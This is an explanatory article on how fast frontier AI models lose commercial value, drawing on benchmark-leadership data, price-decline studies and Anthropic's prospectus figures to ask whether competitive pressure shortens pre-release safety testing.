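# How Quickly AI Models Lose Their Value, and Whether That Shortens Safety Testing

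## What does it mean to say that an AI model loses its value?

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems of their time. A few companies, known as frontier labs and including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, spend very large sums to train them, then sell access through chat products or interfaces that let other companies' software send requests to the model. Within months of a model's release, a rival's model or the lab's own next one usually does the same work better or more cheaply. The older model runs exactly as it did before, but customers will no longer pay as much for it. Economists call this economic depreciation, which is the fall over time in what an asset can still earn, whatever value its owner's accounts show.

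Many observers believe this loss of value governs how labs behave. They argue that a lab has only a short time to earn back the cost of each model, so it cannot afford to delay releasing a finished one and loses weeks in which it might have tested the model for dangerous behaviour. Others think labs hurry because they believe the first to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most intellectual work that people do, though definitions vary) will gain rewards that latecomers cannot share. Both explanations depend on how labs make models and pay for them.

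### Making a model and running it

A lab starts with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. In pre-training, thousands of chips adjust those numbers over weeks or months until the network predicts the next fragment of text well across an enormous body of writing. The resulting network has absorbed a lot of knowledge but follows instructions badly. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the network attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. In the older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from people who compare answers. In a newer form, they come from a program that checks whether a calculation is right or a piece of code works. The newer form produced the "reasoning models" that labs began to release in late 2024.

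Reinforcement learning can continue after a release, so a lab often sells several successive upgrades of one pre-trained base. A model version is any separately released model, including small upgrades, while a model generation is the set of versions that share one large new training effort. For example, The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to June 29, 2026* (2026) reported that Elon Musk described xAI's Grok 4.3 as resting on a "v8 foundation" of half a trillion parameters that had finished training the previous December, with a v9 already in post-training and a run four times the size of v8 due in August. Models have very short lives when each version is counted separately, and counting by generation gives longer lives but a larger training cost to set against each.

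Training is a sunk cost, because no later decision about price or release date brings the money back. Inference, which means using the trained model to answer users, is a running cost that grows with every request. The difference matters most when several labs sell models of about equal quality. Any price above the cost of inference is then better than losing the customer, so competition can push the price down until it covers only inference. Economists call this commoditization.

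Figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, give a rough idea of the size of the two costs. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, covers the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware used the filing to calculate, in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, against revenue of $16.3 billion. That is a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers) of 85%, up from 12% a year earlier. At least another $5.9 billion of computing went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. The split is an estimate, because Anthropic runs its computing as one shared pool and does not disclose how much goes to each use.

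Whether a model repays its training cost depends heavily on how fast its revenue falls. In a hypothetical example, a model that cost $1 billion to train brings in $250 million in its first month at a 60% gross margin, so it starts out earning $150 million of gross profit a month. If revenue held steady, the payback time (how long gross profit takes to equal training cost) would be a little under seven months. If monthly revenue instead halves every *h* months, gross profit over the model's whole life is the initial monthly gross profit times *h* divided by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. With a half-life of six months, the total is about $1.3 billion and payback takes nearly thirteen months. With a half-life of four months, the total is about $870 million, so the model never repays its training cost.

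### Books, chips and weights

Company accounts do not measure this loss. Under American rules, companies record research spending as an expense when it occurs, and Anthropic treats training costs this way, so its balance sheet lists no Claude asset to write down each year. A lab can therefore report a heavy loss while its current model earns a lot, because it is paying for the next one. OpenAI's audited results for 2025, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified, show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Totals like these combine models on sale with models still in training, so nobody can tell from them how fast any one model is losing value. They can also include losses unrelated to models. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, and the Hindustan Times, in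 *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, attributed $72.4 billion of it to notes that investors can swap for shares. Those notes became more valuable as the company did.

Chips also lose value as they wear out and as newer designs do more work per unit of electricity, and their owners write them off over several years. Anthropic has signed five-year leases with Broadcom for Google-designed chips, at a rent of about $161 billion before interest. If a lab replaces its main model every 12 to 18 months, a five-year lease spans three to five replacements, and the same chips can run each new model. Disputes over how long chips last are therefore separate from disputes over how long models last.

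The model itself has no moving parts. The newsletter Ninzaverse takes the case of GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020: its weights have not changed since release, and it is now worth almost nothing. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, build a formal theory on that observation. They write the change in a lab's stock of model capability, *K*, as

d*K*/d*t* = *F*(*C*, *D*) − *δ*(*t*)*K*

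where *F* is what new computing power *C* and data *D* add, and *δ* is the rate of loss. For a factory, an economist would ordinarily treat *δ* as a constant fixed by wear. Zhang and Zhang make it depend on what competitors do. Customers choose by relative capability, so one lab's investment lowers the value of every other lab's existing models, and even the market leader loses value quickly if it stands still. They call this the Red Queen effect, and they describe the spending needed just to hold one's place as an "innovation tax". The result leans on the premise that customers do respond to relative capability. Their simulations introduce no mechanism beyond those in the equations, so they show how the theory plays out and do not test the premise against the market.

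Competition from rivals may not be the only reason an AI model loses value. *Evolving the Productivity Equation* (2025), which treats AI as a new factor of production, attributes the decline to the information inside a model going stale and to technical breakthroughs elsewhere, which can make a recent system obsolete "almost overnight". Stale information would make a model less useful even if its maker had no competitors. One measure of how quickly models lose value is their time in the lead, which the investor Tunguz (2026) puts at an average of 41 days for frontier models.

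### Where the saying came from

The idea that AI models do not hold their value became widely known through a leaked memo. Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated it internally in early April 2023. According to Fortune (2023), he argued that Google was losing its edge to open-source models rather than to OpenAI. His evidence came from the few weeks after Meta announced its LLaMA model in late February. The weights leaked in early March, and outsiders quickly improved the model on cheap hardware. One resulting model, Vicuna, reached more than 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard with only 13 billion parameters, according to Continuous Delivery 2.0's *Google's Internal Memo*. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the memo on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, warning that it was one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it. A "moat", in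 investors' language, is whatever keeps competitors from taking a company's customers. The Stanford group Hazy Research (2023) replied the next day that the large companies' technical moats were eroding but their business and resource moats would remain.

In a post on 4 November 2023, Gavin Baker, chief investment officer of the fund manager Atreides Management, called certain foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build products) "likely the fastest depreciating assets in human history" (Baker, 2023). He later said that he had "ruthlessly" stolen the line from Eric Vishria, a venture capitalist he tagged in the post. Most retellings leave out Baker's condition that the models have neither substantial human feedback nor access to good proprietary data. In the full text, which Readwise preserves, he expected ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Llama to last, but said that even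 those were depreciating and would need a new iteration every 12 to 18 months.

The line spread quickly without its condition. It became the headline of a podcast interview with the investor Michael Eisenberg, 20VC's *Foundation Models are the Fastest Depreciating Asset in History* (2024), and it opens the same podcast's conversation with Vishria three months later, 20VC's *Eric Vishria* (2024). According to All-In Predictions (2025), a site that tracks forecasts by the hosts of the technology podcast All-In, one host credited Baker with the line in 2025 and concluded that language models were "not worth anything" and would all become open source. That July, David Ha, who co-founded the Tokyo lab Sakana AI, made a related claim in a post that Lightnews (2025) mirrors. He wrote that competition had turned frontier models into low-cost commodities, so AI would never have a single winner. Ha's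 claim is about prices among sellers at one moment, whereas Baker's was about what happens to one model over time.

Baker has since softened his view. In a conversation recorded in September 2025 and transcribed by CEO Interviews (2026), he said that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had opened up a lead, and that reasoning models had made the whole business "dramatically better". He explained that user data now feeds back into training, so more users lead to a better product, which draws more users, as has long happened with search engines. His 2023 list was also partly out of date by then. It left out Anthropic, which he had rated a "Crown Prince" at best, and included Meta's Llama, though by 2025 he judged that Meta had "essentially failed". In Newcomer's *The Fastest Depreciating Asset in History, Is Also the Most Valuable?* (2026), the venture investor Jeremy Levine similarly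 argued that a model may lose its value quickly while the company that keeps making models becomes one of the most valuable in the world.

### From lost value to shorter testing

The saying is about assets, and reaching a conclusion about safety takes several more steps. Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, supplied most of them in June 2026. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Ball wrote that labs recoup a significant fraction of a model's training cost in the few months after release. He argued that competition then emerges and margins shrink, so every week of delay cuts into "the narrow window that labs have to make their accounting work". Ball was criticizing the American government for restricting access to new models, and he did not claim in the passage that labs skimp on their own tests. Other observers add that step. The full argument has five steps, each with its own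 assumption.

1. **Models are soon matched.** Rivals, open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone may download and run) or the lab's own next release reach the same capability within months. This assumes that no lab has a lasting technical secret.
2. **Their earnings fall.** Customers switch, or stay only at a lower price. This assumes that buyers care about relative capability and can change supplier easily.
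3. **Training must be paid back fast.** Since the earning period is short, the lab has to recover its outlay early. This assumes that each model has to pay for itself, and that investors or later models will not cover the bill.
4. **Delay is therefore costly.** A month spent waiting is a month of the best earnings lost. This assumes that the earning period closes on a date that rivals set. If it always lasted, say, six months from release, whenever that came, waiting would mostly postpone income.
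5. **Testing is therefore cut.** Managers shorten the test window, the calendar time between a near-final model reaching safety testers and its release. This assumes that testing holds up the release in the first place, and that managers look for the saved time there and not elsewhere.

Each step in the argument can be true to some degree, and the argument is only as strong as its weakest step. If competitors soon match a model but its loyal customers keep paying for it, the developer is under little pressure to move up a release date.

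### The rival explanation: a prize at the end

The other explanation doesn't rely on the chain of five links. Suppose that the first lab to reach AGI, or to reach recursive self-improvement (AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems), gains a lead that nobody can close. The reward is then winner-take-all, and the race ends when one lab gets it. Every month of delay lowers a lab's chance of being first, so testing looks like a disadvantage even if today's models keep their customers for years. In the chain of five links, the reward is a decaying one. A lab earns it for being ahead, and it shrinks as others catch up, so the race never finishes.

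Baker also gave this account in the same 2025 conversation. He said the large technology companies were in a prisoner's dilemma, in which none could stop spending while the others continued. In his view, they were competing for artificial superintelligence and held a "near religious belief" that it would create tens of trillions of dollars of value. He was explaining their spending on data centres, so applying his point to test schedules goes beyond what he said.

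A market can also tip towards one seller without any AGI. Zhang and Zhang derive this outcome from the same data loop that changed Baker's mind. In their analysis, when a lab learns from its users' data faster than the data goes stale, a small early advantage grows until one firm dominates. The "winner" in this case gets an ordinary commercial monopoly on selling models.

The two explanations differ on how much a lab loses by delaying a release. A lab that depends on a short sales period loses income each week the public release is delayed. A lab that cares mainly about the final prize could use a new model internally for research and lose rather little by postponing the public release, provided it had the money to continue. In practice the two motives are hard to separate. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of the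 business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. On that reading, Anthropic needs the prize to stay in the market, which also provides the money to reach it.

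## How long does a new model stay ahead and in use?

The argument that lost value shortens safety testing starts with two claims: that others soon match a new model, and that its earnings then fall. A single figure for how long a model lasts usually covers only one part of this. A model can drop from the top of a ranking while its customers go on paying for it, and a lab can withdraw a model that many people still prefer. Usable data exist on five measures: how long a model leads, how long open-weight models take to match it, how the price of its capabilities falls, how its revenue changes as it ages, and when it is withdrawn from sale.

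### Time in the lead

The research organization Epoch AI combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150, and the original GPT-4 of March 2023 scores about 126. For each model that scored above all earlier ones, the researchers count the days until the next such release. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. From then through June 2026, 17 models held the lead, starting with Claude 3 Opus. Their median lead was about seven weeks, not far from Tunguz's average of 41 days, and the longest, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

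Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported the finding on 8 July, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led the index. An Epoch AI report from 17 November indicates that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the top two places by then.

The seven-week figure counts any higher score as a change of leader. GPT-5's lead ended after 61 days when OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro, which scored 150.5 against 150.0, although the confidence interval around each score is nine or ten points wide. Luck can also prolong a lead. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, just under the 161.3 of GPT-5.5 Pro. Another third of a point would have ended GPT-5.5 Pro's lead after 47 days. The researchers also refit the index as new tests arrive. In the late May data, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored above every earlier model. A few weeks later it scored below two of them and dropped off the list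 of past leaders, although the model itself had not changed.

Epoch AI's researchers acknowledge that several leads would be moderately longer if they counted only statistically significant differences. A lab that releases many small upgrades also shortens the typical lead, even when each one overtakes only the lab's own previous model. Few customers would switch suppliers over half a point on an index. The typical lead of seven weeks therefore measures how often a new model edges ahead, and is a poor guide to how long a model keeps earning revenue.

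### The wait for an open-weight equal

Open-weight models threaten a lab's prices more directly than a rival's flagship does, because any company with enough chips can host one and charge little more than the cost of running it. Epoch AI's researchers found that open-weight models were an average of four months behind the frontier between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, they took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the frontier model of the time had no clear advantage over it.

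"No clear advantage" is a generous standard. The researchers recomputed the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores and counted an open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. When they required a strictly higher score, the average lag grew to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6, the best of any open-weight model in the data for late May. The frontier first passed that score on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5, so the strict lag on 28 May was a little over six months.

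The average gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11. That is about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, so four months looks like the low end of the plausible range. The researchers give two more reasons why they may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their makers tune them harder to the public ones. Closed labs also hold back some of their best models, which the index leaves out because outsiders can't test them.

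The lag has not shrunk. A similar study by the same organization in October 2025 found an average lag of three months since January 2023. Epoch AI's running list, *Open-weight models*, includes a later finding of a six-to-seven-month lag in cybersecurity as of October 2026, with GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai as the best open-weight model. On a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, the lag was about seven months.

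Parity on an index may also matter little if customers don't find the open-weight model good enough for paid work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an August article for the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, that nobody had done economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese model that alarmed investors in January 2025. They judged that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 are different because these models can do many of the coding tasks that produced Anthropic's growth. If they are right, the speed at which open-weight models catch up mattered mostly for benchmarks until the summer of 2026 and has mattered commercially since then.

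### The price of the same work

Labs charge by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long, and charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens the customer sends. The simplest way to track the price of an ability is to fix a benchmark score and follow the price of the cheapest model that reaches it. Epoch AI did this for April 2023 to March 2025 and found a median 50-fold fall in the price per token each year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports that the yearly fall ranged from nine-fold to 900-fold, depending on the score chosen.

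Prices per token can mislead because newer models often use many more tokens. Suppose an older model costs $10 per million tokens and answers a question in 1,000 tokens, for one cent. A newer model costs $2 per million tokens but writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers. Its price per token is a fifth as high, but the answer costs about four cents.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, corrected for this at MIT's FutureTech group. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a whole benchmark by the lowest price on offer at the time, then fitted the equation

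log(cost of the benchmark) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ · logit(score) + *β*₂ · *t*

where *t* is time and the logit, log(*s*/(1 − *s*)) for a score *s*, stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The coefficient *β*₂ gives the rate at which cost changes for a fixed score. On graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics, cost fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Their result for repairing real software was similar but shakier, since it came from 21 price points.

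They give three reasons for finding a much smaller fall than 50-fold. They counted the number of tokens used as well as the price of each. They studied April 2024 to November 2025, which leaves out the first rush of price cuts after GPT-4. They also had almost ten times as many models per benchmark. Their main sample still makes the fall look larger, because it includes only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. When they included every model, the fall was smaller by nearly a factor of two.

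The two groups disagree less when both count the cost of finished work. In September 2026, Emberson and Roodman estimated for Epoch AI that the price of AI falls 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest way to reach a given level of performance across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. Their estimate is a little above the MIT range and far below 50-fold.

Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how fast the whole price list fell at constant quality. Zhu estimated one capability number for each of 782 models from 4,605 benchmark scores, then regressed posted prices on capability and on the month. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price at constant capability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. A 10-fold fall is a fall of 90%, so Zhu's estimate is much slower than MIT's. Part of the reason is that Zhu averaged over the whole list, while the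 others followed only the lowest prices. That doesn't explain the whole difference, because the lowest price among models above the January 2025 median of capability fell only 37% a year, and 57% among the top quarter.

The rate of decline also varies by period. Half of the total decline in Zhu's index came in February and September 2025, as cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the list. The index did not fall from January to July 2026. The estimate also depends on which benchmarks define capability. Dropping six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of models but reduced the estimated yearly fall to about 29%.

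Zhu also reported in the first version that the price per completed task had fallen, but withdrew that result in the November 2026 version. The token counts came from a single measurement in July or August 2026, which Zhu had applied to every earlier month, so the data could not show whether the price per task had fallen or risen.

Zhu found that the posted price of a given model fell only about 7% a year. Sellers rarely cut an old model's price. Instead, they or their rivals release a better model at a similar price, and the old one loses customers. These are list prices, and private discounts may change the result, but if the pattern holds, a model's depreciation shows up mainly in how much customers use it. Among 56 models with published usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many labs' models, Zhu found that quality-adjusted prices fell much faster, about seven-fold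 during 2025. When each model was weighted by the tokens customers sent through it, the fall was about 21-fold, though with wide error margins. That suggests customers gather where the price of ability is falling fastest.

A lab can keep its margin on each task as prices fall if its running costs fall too, which fits the steep rise in Anthropic's gross margin. Gundlach and colleagues compared closed models with open-weight ones, whose prices should be close to the cost of running them, and then removed the effect of cheaper hardware. They attributed about a three-fold yearly fall in prices to better algorithms, more than to either hardware or competition. Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year because top models have grown larger and reason for longer, so customers pay more for the current best while paying much less for what was best a year ago.

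Labs sell cheaper substitutes for their own models. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI launched in July 2026, with GPT-5.5, its flagship from eleven weeks earlier. Luna cost a fifth as much per token. It scored higher on only 9 of the 23 benchmarks that OpenAI reported for both models, but on 7 of the 10 that tested professional and multi-step work. Its recall over very long documents was far worse, at 41% against 82%. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports a comparable claim from Anthropic's prospectus, that customers paid about 40% less per task with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5. This is Anthropic's own claim, made to prospective shareholders.

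### Revenue by age

Anthropic's prospectus also contains the most direct evidence on how revenue changes as a model ages. The finance newsletter OnlyCFO quotes its disclosure that model versions released in the six months to 30 September 2026 brought in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue for the last three of those months. OnlyCFO concluded that Anthropic's gross margin is hard to compare with that of an ordinary software company, which can build a product once and sell it for years.

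Most of that share would appear even if Anthropic's models lost no value, because its revenue grew so quickly. The newsletter Understanding AI gives revenue of $4.7 billion for the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion for the second and, from media reports, $16.8 billion for the third. All of Anthropic's model revenue in the first quarter came from versions released by 31 March, which the 80% figure excludes. If those versions had still earned $4.7 billion in the third quarter, they would have made up 28% of the total, and newer versions 72%.

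The disclosed share is higher than 72%, so revenue from the older versions fell. If the true share was exactly 80%, they earned about $3.4 billion in the third quarter, just under 30% less than six months earlier, which implies a half-life of about a year. At 85% the half-life would be a little under seven months, and at 90% about four. "Over 80%" most naturally means something in the low eighties, which points to the longer half-lives. The difference matters because the hypothetical $1 billion model described earlier never repaid its training cost at a half-life of four months, but would earn well over that cost at a half-life of a year.

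This calculation somewhat understates how far the older versions' sales fell. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in February, so their sales were probably still climbing at the end of March and must have fallen further from their peak than from the first-quarter average. The calculation also covers only one company in one extraordinary year. A lab with flat sales and the same rate of customer movement would report a smaller share from new versions, but the loss would hurt it much more because no surge of new customers would offset it.

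Anthropic counted each version as a new model, and it releases versions quickly. Epoch AI's data list six releases under the name Claude Opus 4 between May 2025 and May 2026. Opus 4.7 followed Opus 4.6 after 70 days, and Opus 4.8 came 42 days later. Some of these versions may share a pre-trained base, but we can't tell which from their names. If 4.6 and 4.7 do, the 80% figure counts revenue from a customer who switched between them as revenue from a new model, even though Anthropic was still earning it from the same large training run. Counting by generation would show a larger share of Anthropic's revenue coming from older models, but how much larger is unknown.

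The lab also causes some of the movement itself. People who subscribe to a chat product tend to use whatever model the lab sets as the default, and they pay the same monthly fee whichever model they use. Anthropic sells both flat subscriptions and metered use, so part of the 80% depends on how it divides subscribers' fees among versions. The figure also doesn't distinguish customers who move to Anthropic's next model from those who leave for OpenAI, although Anthropic loses much less money when a customer stays.

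### Withdrawal from sale

A lab chooses when to stop offering a model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 and planned to remove it from ChatGPT on 14 October, 174 days later, while keeping it in its API, the interface for other companies' software. This difference reflects how easily customers can switch. Chat users can move to a new model easily, but a company that has built a product on a model has adjusted its instructions and checks to that model's behavior. Those instructions and checks can fail with a replacement, even one that scores higher on every test. Rijo notes that Anthropic's prospectus lists, among the risks to customers, the withdrawal of models on which they have built their workflows.

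Retirement dates therefore show only the longest a model could have stayed in use, not how many people were still using it when it was withdrawn. Withdrawing a model also pushes its remaining users onto newer versions, which raises new models' share of revenue even though those customers didn't choose to switch. Open-weight models have no retirement date that ends their use, since nobody can recall files that others have already downloaded.

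How long models stay ahead and how long they stay in use can differ widely, even within a single family such as GPT-5.5. Its Pro version still led the index in June. By July, OpenAI was selling much of the standard version's ability at a fifth of the price. It dropped the standard version from the chat product's schedule in October but planned to keep selling it to software companies afterward.

| Clock | Method | Result | Main weakness |
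|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the lead | Days between releases that top the Epoch Capabilities Index (Epoch AI) | 352 days for GPT-4; median of about seven weeks for the 17 leaders through June 2026 | Tiny margins count as a change of leader |
| Open-weight match | Age of the frontier that the best open-weight model equals (Epoch AI) | About four months in early 2026; six on a stricter test | Probably understates the gap |
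| Price per token for a fixed score | Cheapest model that reaches the score (Epoch AI) | Median fall of 50-fold a year | Ignores the extra tokens that newer models use |
| Cost of a benchmark for a fixed score | Tokens used times lowest price (Gundlach and colleagues) | Fall of 5- to 10-fold a year | Main sample keeps only the best-value models |
| List price at constant capability | Regression across the whole price list (Zhu) | Fall of about 40% a year | Short period; depends on the choice of benchmarks |
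| Revenue by age | Share of a quarter's revenue from versions up to six months old (OnlyCFO, quoting Anthropic) | Over 80% in the third quarter of 2026 | Fast growth alone would give about 72% |
| Withdrawal | Time from release to the lab's retirement date | GPT-5.5: just under six months in ChatGPT, longer in the API | The lab sets the date, whatever the demand |

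## Who takes a model's customers, rival labs or its own successor?

When customers stop using an older version of Claude, the effect on Anthropic's profit depends on where they go. Suppose a business pays Anthropic $1,000 a month to use one version of Claude, and $850 of that is gross profit. If the business moves to the next version and pays the same, Anthropic loses nothing. If it moves to an equally good and cheaper model from another lab, Anthropic loses the whole $850. If Anthropic keeps the business by matching an offer 40% lower, the monthly bill falls to $600 while the cost of serving it remains $150, so gross profit drops to $450.

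When customers move to the lab's own newer model, that is an upgrade, while a move to a rival's equally good model, or a price cut made to prevent one, is commoditization. A lab that competes only with its own next model can test that model for another month while customers keep paying for the current one. A lab whose customers are about to leave for a rival would lose more revenue by waiting, so the argument that fast loss of value shortens safety testing holds only if rivals cause a good part of that loss.

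### Reasons to expect customers to leave

Switching costs, the money and trouble of changing supplier, are low for software that calls a model over the internet. Dubach argues in *AI Models Are the New Rebar* that a developer can often swap one model for another by editing two lines of code, because most suppliers accept requests in the format OpenAI introduced. Dubach compares the labs to the big American steelmakers, which gave up reinforcing bar when small mills undercut them and then lost increasingly profitable products to the same mills.

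In the essay's comparison, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash costs $0.10 per million input tokens and Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs $3.00. But the claim that Alibaba's models are comparable rests on selected benchmarks that Alibaba ran itself. The price gap is much smaller at the top of the market, where Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* (2026).

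Many of Anthropic's customers also have no long-term commitment and can cut their spending at any time (Muppidi and Hirsch, *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*). Usage fees, which end when a customer stops using the models, made up 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 according to Grandhi (2026), in *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test*, and 83% according to The Irish Times (2026). In the same period, 48% of revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Financial Express, 2026). These companies also develop their own models, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could give those models better prices or placement.

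Some buyers were already unhappy about cost by the summer. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports a consultant's account of a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. Matt Rogers, who runs Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential" and growing. These are anecdotes from people with a reason to want lower prices, but according to the Tribune (2026), the prospectus also warns that customers may move to cheaper or open-source models if the extra ability of the best ones doesn't justify the price.

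### Distillation

A lab can catch up faster by distilling the stronger model it wants to match, which means sending that model a very large number of requests and training its own model to reproduce the answers. The lab still needs chips and a decent base model, but it avoids much of the trial and error that the stronger model's developer went through to find good answers.

According to Grandhi, Anthropic's prospectus shows that customers who broke its policies supplied an estimated 5–7% of revenue between January and September 2026, and that Anthropic cut them off in August. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of the $33.2 billion total for those nine months. OnlyCFO interprets most of it as coming from other companies distilling Claude. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) describes the group only as likely to include AI labs that train on Claude's responses.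 Nobody outside Anthropic knows the split, and the amended filing of 2 November added no detail, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*.

If the higher readings are right, some of Anthropic's best customers were buying what they needed to replace it. Outsiders can't distill a model until they can use it, so where rivals catch up mainly through distillation, the time they need to match a model runs from its release. A lab that spends another month on private testing therefore delays those rivals too, and loses less than it would against a rival working to its own schedule.

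### Reasons to expect customers to stay

The most quoted evidence on the other side is Anthropic's net revenue retention of about 900%. The measure takes the customers who were buying a year ago and compares what they spend now with what they spent then:

net revenue retention = (their revenue, July–September 2026) ÷ (their revenue, July–September 2025)

*What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that a group of Anthropic customers who spent $100 a year ago now spends about $900, even after accounting for those who cut back or left. The figure excludes new customers. Anthropic counts everyone who spent at least $1 in the earlier quarter, except subscribers to its fixed-price Pro and Max plans.

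Snowflake, which sells data storage and analysis, reported retention of about 150% when it went public. Protos' *Anthropic outranks most IPOs in history* (2026) makes that comparison and complains that the definition suits Anthropic, since outsiders may never learn how many Pro and Max subscribers leave. The ratio can also hide departures among the customers it does cover. If two customers each spent $100, then one leaves and the other raises its spending to $1,800, retention is 900% even though half the customers are gone. The ratio also doesn't show what the remaining customers spend elsewhere. A company that buys nine times as much from Anthropic as it used to may be buying 20 times as much from OpenAI.

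Even so, the figure and the other disclosures together suggest that these customers did a great deal of upgrading to newer versions of Claude. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was about $1.4 billion. If usage fees made up 83% of that, as they did for 2025 as a whole, the customers in the measure spent about $1.15 billion that quarter and a little over $10 billion in the same quarter a year later, around three-fifths of Anthropic's $17 billion revenue. Versions more than six months old earned less than a fifth of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or under $3.4 billion. Even if these customers accounted for all of that, they would still have spent about $7 billion on versions released since the start of April.

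Commoditization should also shrink gross margins. Anthropic's 85% margin means that customers in the first half of 2026 paid nearly seven times what it cost to serve them. That margin is somewhat overstated because it leaves out what the cloud companies charge for selling Claude. Those fees were about 16 cents on each dollar of cloud sales in 2025, by a Reuters calculation in Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). At that rate, they would take about eight cents of every dollar of Anthropic's total revenue. A reader's comment under OnlyCFO's post suggests that the 2026 fees were at least double that. More importantly, the 85% covers only January to June, before OpenAI and Anthropic cut several prices between July and September.

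Vercel is a platform that routes developers' requests to many labs' models. Open models processed 13% of the text on Vercel in April and more than half in August, according to Hürriyet Daily News, yet Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Since Anthropic handled less than half of the text, developers must have paid it, on average, at least about twice as much per token as they paid everyone else. Developers on Vercel can switch models about as easily as anyone can, and they seem to have moved their routine work to cheap models while still paying more for something that Claude does better.

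Switching is harder for a company whose staff work inside the lab's own products. More than half of Anthropic's customers that spend at least $100,000 a year now use both its developer platform and at least one of its applications, up from around 30% at the end of 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Anthropic's best-known application is Claude Code, which writes and runs software. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that before a large company can adopt a tool like Claude Code, it has to clear the tool with lawyers, pass security and compliance checks, and set it up for everyone. He was explaining why adoption takes time, but a company replacing Claude Code with a rival's tool has to repeat most of these steps.

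### The argument from few sellers

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei also gave a theoretical reason to expect labs to keep their profits. Training frontier models takes so much money and expertise that few companies can do it. A newcomer with $100 billion would still have to master everything the existing labs know, and its entry would reduce the profits that attracted it. He expects the market to settle at "three, maybe four" players, as in cloud computing.

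With so few sellers, he argued, price doesn't fall to cost. He had in mind the Cournot model, in which each firm decides how much to sell while taking the others' output as given. In its simplest form, *n* identical firms each pay *c* to serve one more unit, and the price customers will pay falls in a straight line from a maximum of *a* as total output rises. The price then settles at

*P* = (*a* + *nc*) / (*n* + 1)

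Suppose the most any customer would pay for a task is $20, and the task costs $2 to run. A single seller charges $11, three sellers each charge $6.50, and ten each charge about $3.60. The price approaches $2 only when there are very many sellers.

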